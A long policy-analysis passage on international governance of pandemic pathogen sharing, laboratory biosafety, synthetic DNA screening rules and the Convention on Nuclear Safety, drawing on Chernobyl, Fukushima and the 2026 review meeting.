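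The dispute over benefits now extends to the duty to report. In September 2026, many developed countries wanted states to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. The EU feared that governments would otherwise keep quiet about discoveries that posed no immediate danger. Other states objected that their scientists might find such a virus in remote wildlife, and wanted to assess the risk first. According to Ramakrishnan's (2026) report for the Third World Network, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, one delegate from a developing country went further and made sharing itself conditional on contracts and benefits in the early stages of an outbreak. The Network supports the developing countries' demands. However, Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty* reports that the EU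 has accepted, to a limited extent, that companies should share some products in international emergencies that fall short of a pandemic.

### The missing United States and the 2027 deadline

The United States took no part in the final deal. President Trump ordered its withdrawal from WHO in January 2025, which took effect a year later. The United States had been WHO's largest contributor, and in May 2025 WHO's members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27, about a fifth less than WHO had first proposed. The smaller budget leaves less money for the help with core capacities that poor states depend on.

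An American manufacturer could still sign a contract with WHO. But the Agreement would not oblige the US government to let the doses leave the country, and in 2021 that government used its priority over domestic production to supply Americans first. The absence of the United States also weakens control over sequence data. If GenBank continues to offer sequences to anonymous users, a company can get them there without signing a contract, whichever model the other states choose. The remaining members could make this less common by requiring companies to sign contracts before selling in their markets, since most large American drug companies sell abroad.

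The November 2026 round ended after two weeks without a final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that the Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, spoke of significant progress on both access and benefits. Negotiators will meet again in January, February and March 2027, and hope to submit the annex to the Assembly in May.

If the Assembly adopts it then, governments can begin to sign the Agreement, and 60 of them must complete their own procedures before it takes effect. Greenup and Morich (2025) warned in *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted* that this stage could take years. The amended Regulations, by comparison, were in force for 182 states less than 16 months after their adoption. The May 2025 resolution urges states to follow the Agreement's provisions voluntarily if a pandemic emergency arises before it takes effect.

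## Dangerous pathogens in laboratories and made-to-order DNA

The International Health Regulations mainly concern what governments do once an outbreak has begun. A laboratory accident can start an outbreak, and so could someone who orders the DNA of a dangerous virus from a commercial supplier. States have agreed on very few binding rules to prevent either, so each country decides for itself how closely to supervise work with live pathogens and synthetic DNA. Governments cannot simply ban this work, because scientists need these materials to develop vaccines and tests.

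Most countries sort laboratories into four biosafety levels (BSL). LIMSWiki's *Biosafety level* describes BSL-1 as suitable for well-characterised agents that do not cause disease in healthy people. BSL-2 is for moderate hazards, and BSL-3 is for agents that can cause serious disease when people inhale them. BSL-4 is for the deadliest agents, which often have no vaccine or treatment. Staff at this level wear suits with their own air supply or work through sealed cabinets.

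### Infections that began in laboratories

WHO declared the SARS epidemic contained in July 2003, but within a year the virus had infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. A student in Singapore caught it in August 2003 from contaminated samples of a different virus, and a researcher in Taiwan caught it in a military laboratory that December. Neither man infected anyone else, but the researcher flew to a conference in Singapore before he fell ill, so Singapore had to quarantine people who had met him.

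The Beijing accident was worse. Two researchers at the National Institute of Virology fell ill in the spring of 2004, and one of them travelled by train to Anhui province and back. She infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected others. Nine people were infected before the authorities ended the outbreak by isolating patients and quarantining hundreds of contacts. All nine were in China, but an infected researcher could just as easily have taken an international flight.

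The Taiwanese laboratory had the highest containment level, BSL-4, but this did not protect against a mistake by the person working inside. Other countries' safety depends on how staff behave and how quickly their employer notices an infection, as well as on the building.

A much larger outbreak may also have come from research. An H1N1 influenza virus that had died out in people in 1957 reappeared in northeast China in May 1977, then in the Soviet Union, and soon spread around the world. It was almost identical to strains from 1950. Influenza viruses change constantly as they circulate, so this one had probably been frozen in the intervening years. *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences* gives a laboratory accident or an escape from a live-vaccine trial as the most likely origin.

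*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* treats an accidental release as a fact, whereas *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* calls human negligence only likely. The latter adds that experts at a WHO meeting in April 1976 urged extreme caution over live vaccines made from a related strain, because they had heard that several investigators planned to make them. The genetic evidence strongly suggests that the virus had been stored, but it cannot identify the institution or show whether the virus escaped from a laboratory or from vaccinated volunteers. Stricter containment would have prevented an escape from a laboratory but not from a vaccine trial.

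A single mistake can also reach many countries directly. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity* reports that in 2005 laboratories in 18 countries accidentally received an H2N2 influenza virus in kits for testing their accuracy. People born since 1968 had never been exposed to this subtype and had no immunity to it. WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told the laboratories to destroy the samples.

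### Voluntary laboratory standards and a weapons ban without inspectors

The international safety standards for laboratories are voluntary. WHO has published a biosafety manual since 1983. In the fourth edition, from 2020, it advises each laboratory to assess the risk of a procedure and choose its precautions accordingly, instead of following one fixed level for each pathogen. A laboratory with little money can then spend it where the danger is greatest. But two laboratories doing the same work may reach different conclusions, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether either is safe enough.

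ISO 35001 is a management standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. To meet it, a laboratory must identify its hazards, assign responsibility for them, train its staff, and investigate incidents. An outside auditor can check that it does these things, but the standard sets no maximum accident rate, and no international rule requires laboratories to follow it.

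In May 2024 the World Health Assembly adopted a resolution on laboratory biological risk. According to IFBA, a federation of biosafety associations, the resolution calls on states to include these risks in national plans, train staff and promote a culture of safety. WHO is to give technical help and convene discussions on developing standards. The resolution imposes no deadline or penalty. A 2005 resolution had urged states to review the safety of their laboratories, and WHO was still reporting on its progress two decades later.

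The Biological Weapons Convention is binding, but it covers weapons, not accidents. It entered into force in 1975, and nearly every state is now a party. Parties promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. No inspectors check whether they comply. Verification would be difficult because the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons, so inspectors would often have to judge the owner's intent.

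The Soviet Union was a party to such a treaty when anthrax killed dozens of people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* recounts that officials blamed contaminated meat. Investigators found that the cases lay in a line downwind from a military plant, and later inquiries linked them to an accidental release from a weapons programme.

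Governments spent six years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and site visits to the Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that visits would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of its drug companies and biodefence programme. A state can still complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Convention has no standing body of inspectors to send. Russia complained in October 2022 about laboratories in Ukraine. The Council voted down its request for an investigation, with two states in favour, three against and ten abstaining.

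Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to keep biological weapons and related materials away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Each government chooses its own measures, so the resolution sets a shared aim but no common safety standard.

### What the Global BioLabs survey found

No international body keeps a complete register of high-risk laboratories, but researchers at King's College London and George Mason University have tried to fill part of this gap from public sources. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* counted 69 BSL-4 laboratories across 27 countries, ten more than two years earlier. Of these, 51 were in operation, 3 were under construction and 15 were planned, according to RSIS (2024), a Singaporean school of international studies.

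If all these laboratories carried the same small yearly chance of a serious escape, opening the 18 new ones would raise the combined chance by about 35%. The increase would be larger if the new laboratories had weaker supervision, a concern raised in the survey. In the survey, most of the planned laboratories were in countries with relatively low scores for stability and governance.

According to congressional testimony by Koblentz (2023), one of the survey's leaders, it also rated national oversight of biosafety (preventing accidents), biosecurity (preventing theft and misuse) and dual-use research (legitimate studies whose results somebody could use to cause harm). Only seven of the 27 countries received a "good" overall score (Dark Daily, *Of 27 BSL-4 labs assessed, Global Biolabs ranked only seven as having*). King's College London's *Boom in labs handling dangerous pathogens* (2023)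 reports that biosafety was generally stronger than biosecurity, and that dual-use oversight was the weakest.

These scores describe national rules and institutions, not how carefully people work in a particular laboratory. The Global Health Security Index also scored national systems, and it did little to predict COVID-19 outcomes. The count also leaves out most of the relevant laboratories. Scientists often study influenza viruses and coronaviruses at lower levels than BSL-4, and CSET's *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications* notes that no comprehensive list of BSL-3 facilities exists. So the survey is good evidence that oversight differs widely between countries, but it helps little in estimating how likely an escape is.

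A government that funds research abroad can set conditions on it. In July 2026 the United States stopped federal funding, at home and abroad, for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that could make a biological agent more harmful. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* says the policy also prohibits collaborations involving designated countries and institutions of concern. The policy may keep American money out of risky projects, but a foreign laboratory with other funding can continue them, and American scientists will then know less about its work.

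### What DNA suppliers check

Researchers now often order DNA online instead of extracting it from an organism. The supplier builds the sequence of chemical letters that the customer specifies and ships it, sometimes to another country. Some laboratories make DNA in-house with benchtop machines. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) identifies this as the event that prompted private groups to act against misuse.

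Suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check whether the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the product. If something looks suspicious, staff ask about the customer's institution and purpose before they fill, delay or refuse the order. Many sequences from dangerous organisms have ordinary uses in vaccine research, so a person must decide what to do with the orders that the software flags.

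Industry wrote the first common standard. In 2009 several companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and adopted a protocol for checking sequences and customers, which they updated in 2017, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The US government followed with voluntary guidance in 2010. ISO 20688-2, published in 2024, mainly covers the production and quality of synthetic genes but also includes screening requirements. Customers can require the standard in a contract, and auditors can check whether suppliers follow it.

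*Double-Edged DNA*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, made a reasonable early case for industry guidelines with government encouragement, arguing that regulations take a long time to write and are hard to change when technology moves quickly. Events have partly supported this. In October 2025 a study in *Science* revealed a weakness in screening software, and the software's makers had shipped fixes before the paper appeared. A regulator might have taken longer, but a voluntary system cannot make every supplier install the fixes.

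The consortium has estimated that its members hold about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. But *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers have publicly identifiable screening, though some of the others may screen without announcing it. The number of providers that do not screen matters more than their share of the market, because a person with bad intentions needs only one willing provider.

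### The law in four jurisdictions

| Jurisdiction | Main instrument | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers; full force in October 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance of October 2024 | Asks suppliers and users to screen, but does not oblige them |
| European Union | Commission proposal for a Biotech Act, December 2025 | Would make screening compulsory for certain high-risk products once Parliament and Council adopt it |
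| China | Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021 | Regulates laboratories and biotechnology research, with no specific duty to screen DNA orders |

The American rules have changed twice in under three years. The White House science office (OSTP) issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in 2024, following President Biden's executive order on AI. It required researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. The first stage was due to begin on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* notes that his order was also meant to cover research without federal funding, an estimated 25% of the work on human pathogens in the United States.

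The replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its terms. To become certified, a supplier must check orders of 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

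NIST will also test suppliers and software with realistic trial orders, whereas the old framework relied largely on suppliers' own assurances. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would have enough money to do so much work in so little time.

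The policy still does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, although the 2025 order aimed to cover them. A later president can also revise the policy without consulting Congress. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would close the first gap by directing the Secretary of Commerce to make all gene synthesis providers screen orders and customers. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a similar House bill. California is considering its own law.

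The proposed EU Biotech Act would apply the same rules in all 27 member states. According to the Council of the EU documents containing the proposal, differing or missing national rules raise costs, distort competition and weaken prevention. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* adds that the Act would cover benchtop equipment and set up an advisory group to monitor new risks, including those from AI models in biology.

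China matters here because it has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. ChinaTalk warns that customers could avoid US-only rules by ordering from a more permissive country. This regulatory arbitrage would not require any supplier to relocate. ChinaTalk proposes that the two governments discuss screening in their AI talks, since it is fairly easy to verify and costs AI developers almost nothing.

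### Who pays for screening

A DNA supplier that screens its orders has to pay for software and staff, and it delays some orders and loses others. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, complains that rivals who skip these checks may win the business, and he asks Congress for enforceable rules. Suppliers therefore have the same incentive to free-ride as states do.

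Screening orders becomes relatively more expensive as made-to-order DNA gets cheaper. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University explained in WNYC's *As Made-To-Order DNA Gets Cheaper, Keeping It Out Of The Wrong Hands* that screening costs stay roughly fixed as gene prices fall, because a highly paid employee must investigate each doubtful order. If screening costs $5 an order, it adds 5% to a production cost of $100, and 25% once that cost falls to $20.

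A purchasing condition changes the calculation by taking customers away from suppliers that do not screen. Suppose a supplier earns $20 on an average order before paying for screening, which costs $5. Let f be the share of its orders from customers who may buy only from certified suppliers. If it screens every order, it keeps all its customers and earns $15 on each. If it screens none, it still earns $20 an order but loses the share f. Screening is more profitable if

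20 − 5 > (1 − f) × 20, which means that f must exceed 25%.

A supplier that sells mainly to American universities will easily pass this threshold. One that sells only to private firms has an f of zero and no financial reason to screen. A supplier with both kinds of customer might do best by screening only the orders it must, and NTI points out that it isn't required to screen the others. A law covering every sale raises f to 100% in the countries that adopt it.

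The same calculation shows how a few large markets could set a standard for foreign suppliers. If Americans place 15% of a foreign company's orders and Europeans another 15%, the two laws together make screening worthwhile, though neither would alone. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argue that American market-access requirements may spread screening worldwide without a treaty. However, a foreign supplier could screen only its exports to those markets, unless the market-access condition required it to screen all its orders, wherever the customer is.

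### A binding rule and its costs

In June 2026 scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping in an open letter, reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Major American suppliers also support legislation, and they have a commercial interest in a universal rule because it would burden competitors that do not yet screen. That interest does not make the argument wrong, but Mehta and Hopkins warn of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies gain too much influence over the rules. Large suppliers could, for instance, favour requirements that small ones cannot afford.

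Researchers would face delays and paperwork. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology supports the new American policy but expects it to add greatly to the work of institutions' biosafety officers, 王 reports. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, because synthesis is not the only way to obtain a dangerous pathogen. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural outbreaks.

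Screening also shows suppliers, and sometimes the police, what scientists are working on. A drug company's orders can reveal a product years before launch, and eight years of customer records would be valuable to a thief or a hostile government. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, addresses part of this problem with free screening that encrypts a sequence before checking it, so the foundation never sees the order. Suppliers still need to identify customers, however, and officials may still treat a foreign-sounding name as grounds for suspicion.

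Publishing a list of providers that screen would help honest customers and foreign regulators, but it would also point criminals to the remaining providers. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, which funds projects in this field, therefore want policies to preserve some uncertainty. By 2030 they want more than 80% of providers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies to the providers that screen, a dangerous order sent to a random provider would be recognised about 72% of the time. If the sender knew which providers did not screen, that chance could fall to zero. Confidential inspections would avoid exposing those providers, but other governments would have to trust inspectors whose findings they could not read.

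Zakaria and colleagues find that many providers in poorer countries have no screening mandate because their governments have not yet dealt with the subject, and seldom because anyone opposes it. They suggest letting countries adopt screening gradually, starting with simple measures. Free software removes only part of the expense, since somebody must still investigate flagged orders and keep the system up to date. The *Hindustan Times* article proposes that India provide this upkeep as an affordable service to laboratories across the Global South. Without such help, a strict law in Europe or America could cut off suppliers in poorer countries from their best customers, leaving them to serve only buyers who do not ask for screening.

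## Nuclear power after Chernobyl

Fallout from a nuclear power plant can cross borders within days, although the plant itself cannot move to a country with laxer rules. Early on 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine, and the Soviet government did not warn other countries. Two days later a worker at Sweden's Forsmark plant, more than 1,000 kilometres away, set off a radiation alarm. Swedish scientists traced the contamination to the Soviet Union, which confirmed the accident that evening.

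The Chernobyl accident gave other governments two reasons to care how the Soviet Union ran its reactors. The first was the fallout, which wind and rain spread over much of Europe. Governments had to test food and restrict its sale, and Britain kept restrictions on sheep from some upland farms until 2012. The Soviet Union paid other countries no compensation. The second reason was that the accident hurt the nuclear industry even in countries with safer reactors. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy then closed its plants.

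Governments turned to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. At a special session on 24–26 September 1986, its members adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents and the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). Flakus and Johnson, two IAEA officials, stress that this was only five months after the accident. Negotiators could move fast because the IAEA had already issued non-binding guidelines on both subjects.

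Under the notification convention, a state must promptly warn others of an accident if radioactive material may cross a border and endanger people there. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, directly to the states at risk or through the IAEA. Under the assistance convention, a state can ask for experts and equipment, and the others decide what they can offer. Both treaties deal with what happens after an accident, and governments took eight more years to agree on a treaty about preventing one.

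### The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety

In 1991, an IAEA conference declared that safety should be enforced mainly at national level, but also saw a need for an international approach. Experts from some 50 countries then met seven times between 1992 and 1994 to draft a treaty. Jankowitsch and Flakus's *International convention on nuclear safety* calls the treaty the first international legal instrument to directly address the safety of nuclear power plants. Representatives of 84 countries adopted it without a vote in June 1994, and it entered into force in October 1996.

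The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) covers civil nuclear power plants on land, but not research reactors, military reactors or nuclear-powered ships. Its preamble leaves responsibility for safety with the state that has jurisdiction over the plant. Some of the convention's duties are fairly firm. Every party must have a licensing system, inspect its plants and be able to suspend or revoke a licence. Article 8 also requires each party to give its regulator adequate authority, staff and money, and to separate the regulator effectively from any body that promotes nuclear energy.

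Articles 10 to 19 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety cover most of what makes a plant safe, including its site, design, staff and emergency plans. Each article requires a state only to take "the appropriate steps" towards a stated aim. Article 18, for instance, calls for several reliable layers of protection against a release but sets no numerical standard for their reliability. Article 15 requires limits on radiation doses, but each state sets its own.

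Article 6 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety deals with plants that already existed when a state joined. The state must review their safety and urgently make all "reasonably practicable" improvements. If it cannot bring a plant up to the required level, it should plan to shut the plant down, but it may consider its energy supply and the economic impact when deciding how soon. A country that depends on an old reactor can therefore keep it running for a long time without clearly breaking the treaty.

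States answer for these duties through peer review. Each government reports on its own compliance and answers written questions from the others before a meeting held about every three years. At the meeting, the parties divide into groups that include countries with many reactors, countries with few and countries with none. Each country presents its report to its group, which then agrees by consensus on a list of good practices and remaining challenges. Since the country under review belongs to the group, harsh criticism is unlikely to get into the final text.

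The review does not include plant inspections. If two parties disagree about what the Convention means, Article 29 requires them only to consult each other at a meeting. A country is not fined for a poor review, and its plants can still sell electricity, whereas a country's airlines can lose foreign routes after a poor safety audit.

### Why the drafters wanted an incentive convention

The drafting group agreed in October 1992 that the treaty should have an "incentive character". Governments were expected to improve because they would have to assess themselves regularly and explain the results to foreign colleagues. Jankowitsch and Flakus describe a learning process in which the meeting completes work done at home and is not a detailed inspection of each national programme.

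The treaty's use of general principles also had a strategic purpose. *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1995), a U.S. Department of State letter recommending ratification, explained that states could join early and apply these principles while they were still building up their own regulators. It singled out countries with older Soviet-designed reactors, which posed a greater risk than newer models. Strict technical limits would probably have kept those countries out of the treaty, because joining would have meant closing reactors they relied on. The drafters faced the same choice as the ten states in the earlier example, and they chose a weak standard that the riskiest members would accept.

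Stronger incentives later led some countries to close these reactors. The EU made closure a condition of membership for Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria. They shut eight older Soviet-designed reactors between 2002 and 2009 and received European money to help with the costs. Russia, which was not seeking membership, modified its remaining Chernobyl-type reactors and kept several running.

The IAEA's safety standards contain the technical detail that the Convention leaves out, and range from broad principles to guides on particular subjects such as earthquakes. According to the IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles*, these principles bind the IAEA in its own operations, and states in any operation that the IAEA assists. Otherwise states can choose whether to adopt them, and many governments have written parts of the standards into national law.

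The IAEA also sends teams of foreign experts to examine a plant or a national regulator, but only if the government invites them. These safety missions are separate from the inspections that verify nuclear material, which most states must accept under binding agreements. People who propose an IAEA for AI often have the inspections in mind.

### What peer review missed at Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power and cooling at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Three reactors melted down, and more than 160,000 people fled. Japan had been a party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS) from the start. In its 2010 report to the other parties, it had claimed to have "ensured implementation of the CNS".

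Hibbs (2015), in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*, concludes that Japan had apparently not upheld the Convention on Nuclear Safety's rules on licensing, oversight and siting, and especially Article 8 on the regulator's independence. Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. This was public knowledge, and other parties could have objected at the review meetings of 2002, 2005 and 2008. IAEA experts invited by Japan in 2007 advised it to clarify the division of work between its safety bodies. Japan created a more independent regulator only in 2012, after the Fukushima accident.

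In 2008 TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could strike the site, far above the height the plant was built to withstand. TEPCO did not give the regulator this figure until four days before the disaster in March 2011. Foreign peer reviewers had little chance of noticing the danger, because they read the Japanese government's own report and the government did not have the figure. An inspector with access to the company's files might have found it.

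So Fukushima is strong evidence that peer review can leave even a visible breach uncorrected for years. It does not show that peer review never works, because no one notices when a government quietly fixes a shortcoming after other countries ask about it.

Soon after the Fukushima accident, Russia and Switzerland proposed making the IAEA's reviews and safety standards compulsory. Hibbs reports that China, India and the United States, among others, rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty. In September 2011, the IAEA's members instead adopted an action plan that relied on voluntary measures.

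### Switzerland's amendment

Switzerland tried again in December 2013 with an amendment to Article 18, reproduced in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015). Operators would have had to design and build plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases "causing long-term off-site contamination". The same objectives would also have been applied to existing plants to identify and carry out "appropriate safety improvements".

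Existing plants were the main point of dispute and accounted for most of the danger. The IAEA's safety advisers have suggested a target of at most one accident with severe core damage per 10,000 years of operation for existing reactors, and one per 100,000 years for new ones. If the world had 400 old reactors and 60 new ones that exactly met these targets, the chance of at least one such accident somewhere would be about 4% a year, of which the new reactors would contribute only 0.06 percentage points. If the old reactors met the new target, the total would fall to about 0.5%. These are design targets, not measured rates, and many core-damage accidents would release little radiation. But they show why a rule covering only new plants would do little for decades. In 2015, more than half of the world's 438 reactors were at least 30 years old.

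At their meeting in spring 2014, the parties voted by a two-thirds majority to call a diplomatic conference on the proposed amendment. A working group chaired by the Argentine ambassador, Rafael Grossi, spent seven months looking for a compromise. Most European countries supported the amendment, while the United States and Russia led the opposition. Dahl's *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step* reports that Canada also signalled opposition.

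Cost was one objection. European governments had long required operators to keep upgrading old plants, and Hibbs explains that operators could afford this because they sold electricity in regulated, monopolistic markets. American plants faced competition from cheap natural gas. Their regulator generally required upgrades beyond adequate protection only if the benefit justified the cost, and it favoured cheaper measures such as portable pumps and generators. US experts acknowledged that major compulsory refits might close many plants. Bloomberg's *EU Said to Bow to U.S. Pressure to Limit Nuclear Safety Upgrades* cites industry estimates that European utilities were paying four to five times as much for upgrades as American ones. The US government insisted that its opposition had nothing to do with cost.

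American officials emphasised that an amendment would take years to ratify and that some states might never ratify it. A senior State Department official told Dahl, "You are trying to drop a Ferrari engine into a Volkswagen." *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015) reports that others worried stricter duties would put off countries already reluctant to submit fully to peer review.

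Some governments found the text unclear because it didn't specify which upgrades would be enough. Each reactor maker wanted its government to make sure that a later interpretation would not favour a rival's design. Hibbs gives the example of the American AP1000, which is designed to keep molten fuel inside the reactor vessel, while its French and Russian competitors catch the fuel in a structure underneath.

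The concern about ratification was justified. Of the 77 parties, 52 could have adopted the amendment at the conference, but it would have entered into force only after 58 had ratified it, and then only for those that had. The delay would likely have been long. The parties to another nuclear treaty, on protecting nuclear material from theft, adopted an amendment in 2005 that took effect only in 2016.

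Hans Wanner, head of the Swiss nuclear regulator ENSI, decided that winning a vote would be counterproductive. In ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, he argued that many reactors would remain exempt if the United States, China and India did not consent. Together with Russia and Canada, these countries ran nearly 200 of the world's 438 reactors. Most of the countries willing to ratify the amendment had little need for it, because they either had no nuclear plants or already had similar requirements at home.

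### The Vienna Declaration and the European directive

The conference met for one day, on 9 February 2015. The parties agreed to proceed by consensus and unanimously adopted a political statement in place of the amendment. The IAEA's *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety* (2015) contains much of what Switzerland had proposed, and Wanner considered it more specific in some respects. But it isn't legally binding, and its principles guide the parties only "as appropriate".

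The EU had already written a similar objective into law in July 2014. Germany's environment ministry describes the Vienna Declaration as carrying the EU's objectives over into the Convention.

| | Swiss amendment (not adopted) | Vienna Declaration, 2015 | EU Directive 2014/87/Euratom |
|---|---|---|---|
| New plants | Avoid releases that cause long-term contamination outside the site | Same aim, and avoid early or very large releases | Avoid early or very large releases |
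| Existing plants | Same objectives, to identify "appropriate" improvements | Regular assessments and "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements | Same objective as a reference for "reasonably practicable" improvements |
| Legal force | Binding on states that ratified it | None | Binding on all EU members |
| If a state falls short | Questions at review meetings | Questions at review meetings | The European Commission can take it to court |

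Even the binding directive requires only reasonably practicable improvements to old plants, so European regulators must still judge how much is enough. The directive differs mainly in how it is enforced. The Commission can sue a member state that does not put the directive into national law or apply it properly, and the EU's Court of Justice can eventually impose fines. EU members must also invite a foreign peer review of their regulator at least every ten years and jointly examine a chosen technical subject every six years. Russia and Switzerland had wanted similar duties for the whole world in 2011.

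Critics thought Europe had given in too easily. Henry Sokolski, who runs an American non-proliferation centre, told Bloomberg that "the European Union simply blinked." However, while the EU could demand closures from countries that wanted to join it, it had no means of compelling the United States or Russia, which wanted nothing comparable from it.

### Did plants become safer?

Operators and regulators made many changes after Fukushima without waiting for a new treaty. Grossi told the 2015 conference that nearly all parties with nuclear plants had reassessed how well the plants would withstand extreme events, or had promised to. France was installing reinforced bunkers, back-up power and emergency cooling. The American industry had reportedly spent billions of dollars. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said he had seen concrete improvements at every plant he had visited since the accident.

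The construction work was real, although Amano and Grossi had reasons to present progress in a good light. It is much harder to attribute that work to the Convention. Regulators would have reacted to three meltdowns in any case, and both supporters and opponents of the Swiss amendment upgraded their plants. Nearly every country with reactors is a party to the Convention, so there is no good comparison group. Spending is also a poor measure of safety, because a cheap portable pump may remove as much risk as an expensive bunker. Hibbs thinks the Convention may well have raised standards but that its success "can't really be quantified".

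Individual reviews do at least produce findings that a regulator can use domestically. After Switzerland's review in 2026, ENSI (2026) reported that the country still had a high level of safety but needed to invest in technical expertise and in retaining knowledge. Such a finding may help a regulator argue for a larger budget. However, Switzerland already wanted stricter rules than most countries, so its experience is weak evidence of how a reluctant government would respond.

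### The 2026 review meeting

The latest review took place in Vienna in April 2026. By then the Convention had 98 parties, 37 of which had nuclear power plants operating, under construction or permanently shut down. Iran, which has a power reactor at Bushehr, was still not a party. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026) records how many of the 98 parties missed a step in the review process.

| Shortcoming | Number of parties |
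|---|---|
| Submitted no national report | 13 |
| Submitted a report late | 11 |
| Asked no written questions | 33 |
| Did not attend | 11 |
| Attended but gave no presentation | 8 |

Almost a quarter of the parties reported late or not at all. The danger is smaller than this suggests, because none of the 13 that sent no report has a nuclear power plant. China was the only country with operating plants that reported late. The parties answered all but 79 of the 5,481 written questions. However, Bangladesh was one of the three countries that did not respond to their questions, and it had particular reason to take advice because it was building its first nuclear plant.

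In both 2023 and 2026, 89% of parties took part in the Convention's review meeting. *Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*, an article in an Oxford yearbook, puts the 2023 figure at 81 of 91 parties. The 2023 meeting combined two review rounds after the pandemic, so parties went six years without a full review, although the Convention sets a maximum of three. The groups in 2026 identified 164 challenges and 57 suggestions, but delegates noticed that different groups were judging by different standards.

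The meeting also showed that leaving safety to the state with jurisdiction works badly when two states claim the same plant, a situation the drafters had not provided for. Russian forces have occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest in Europe, since March 2022. Ukraine told the other parties that it could only partly meet its obligations because it had lost control of the plant. In its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026), the UK government blamed the Russian presence for keeping Ukraine's regulator from doing its job. Russia claims the plant as its own, and the parties could only record their disagreement.

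### Membership, candour and unequal protection

Supporters of soft duties can point to the growth in membership, from 77 parties in 2015 to 98. Egypt joined after the 2023 meeting and is building its first plant, so foreign regulators can question its plans before the reactors start up. Countries without reactors can also question neighbours whose accidents could harm them. But joining requires very little of a government. Liberia joined in the same period and neither submitted a report nor attended.

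The other argument for soft duties is that officials may admit weaknesses more readily if they do not fear a penalty. Article 27 keeps the debates confidential for the same reason. Peers' questions can be detailed. In 2014 the US regulator had to release 298 pages of them to Bloomberg under a freedom-of-information law, covering subjects from emergency communications to human error. Japan's record shows that officials can also use a report to reassure their peers, and confidentiality then makes it harder for outsiders to challenge them.

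Both arguments leave open the objection that the Convention protects people unequally. A Belgian living near an old reactor can rely on European law and, indirectly, on a court, while someone near a similar reactor in Armenia depends on the national regulator and on whatever foreign colleagues can persuade it to do. The Vienna Declaration has not closed this gap, and the Swiss amendment would not have closed it either if the states concerned had refused to ratify it.

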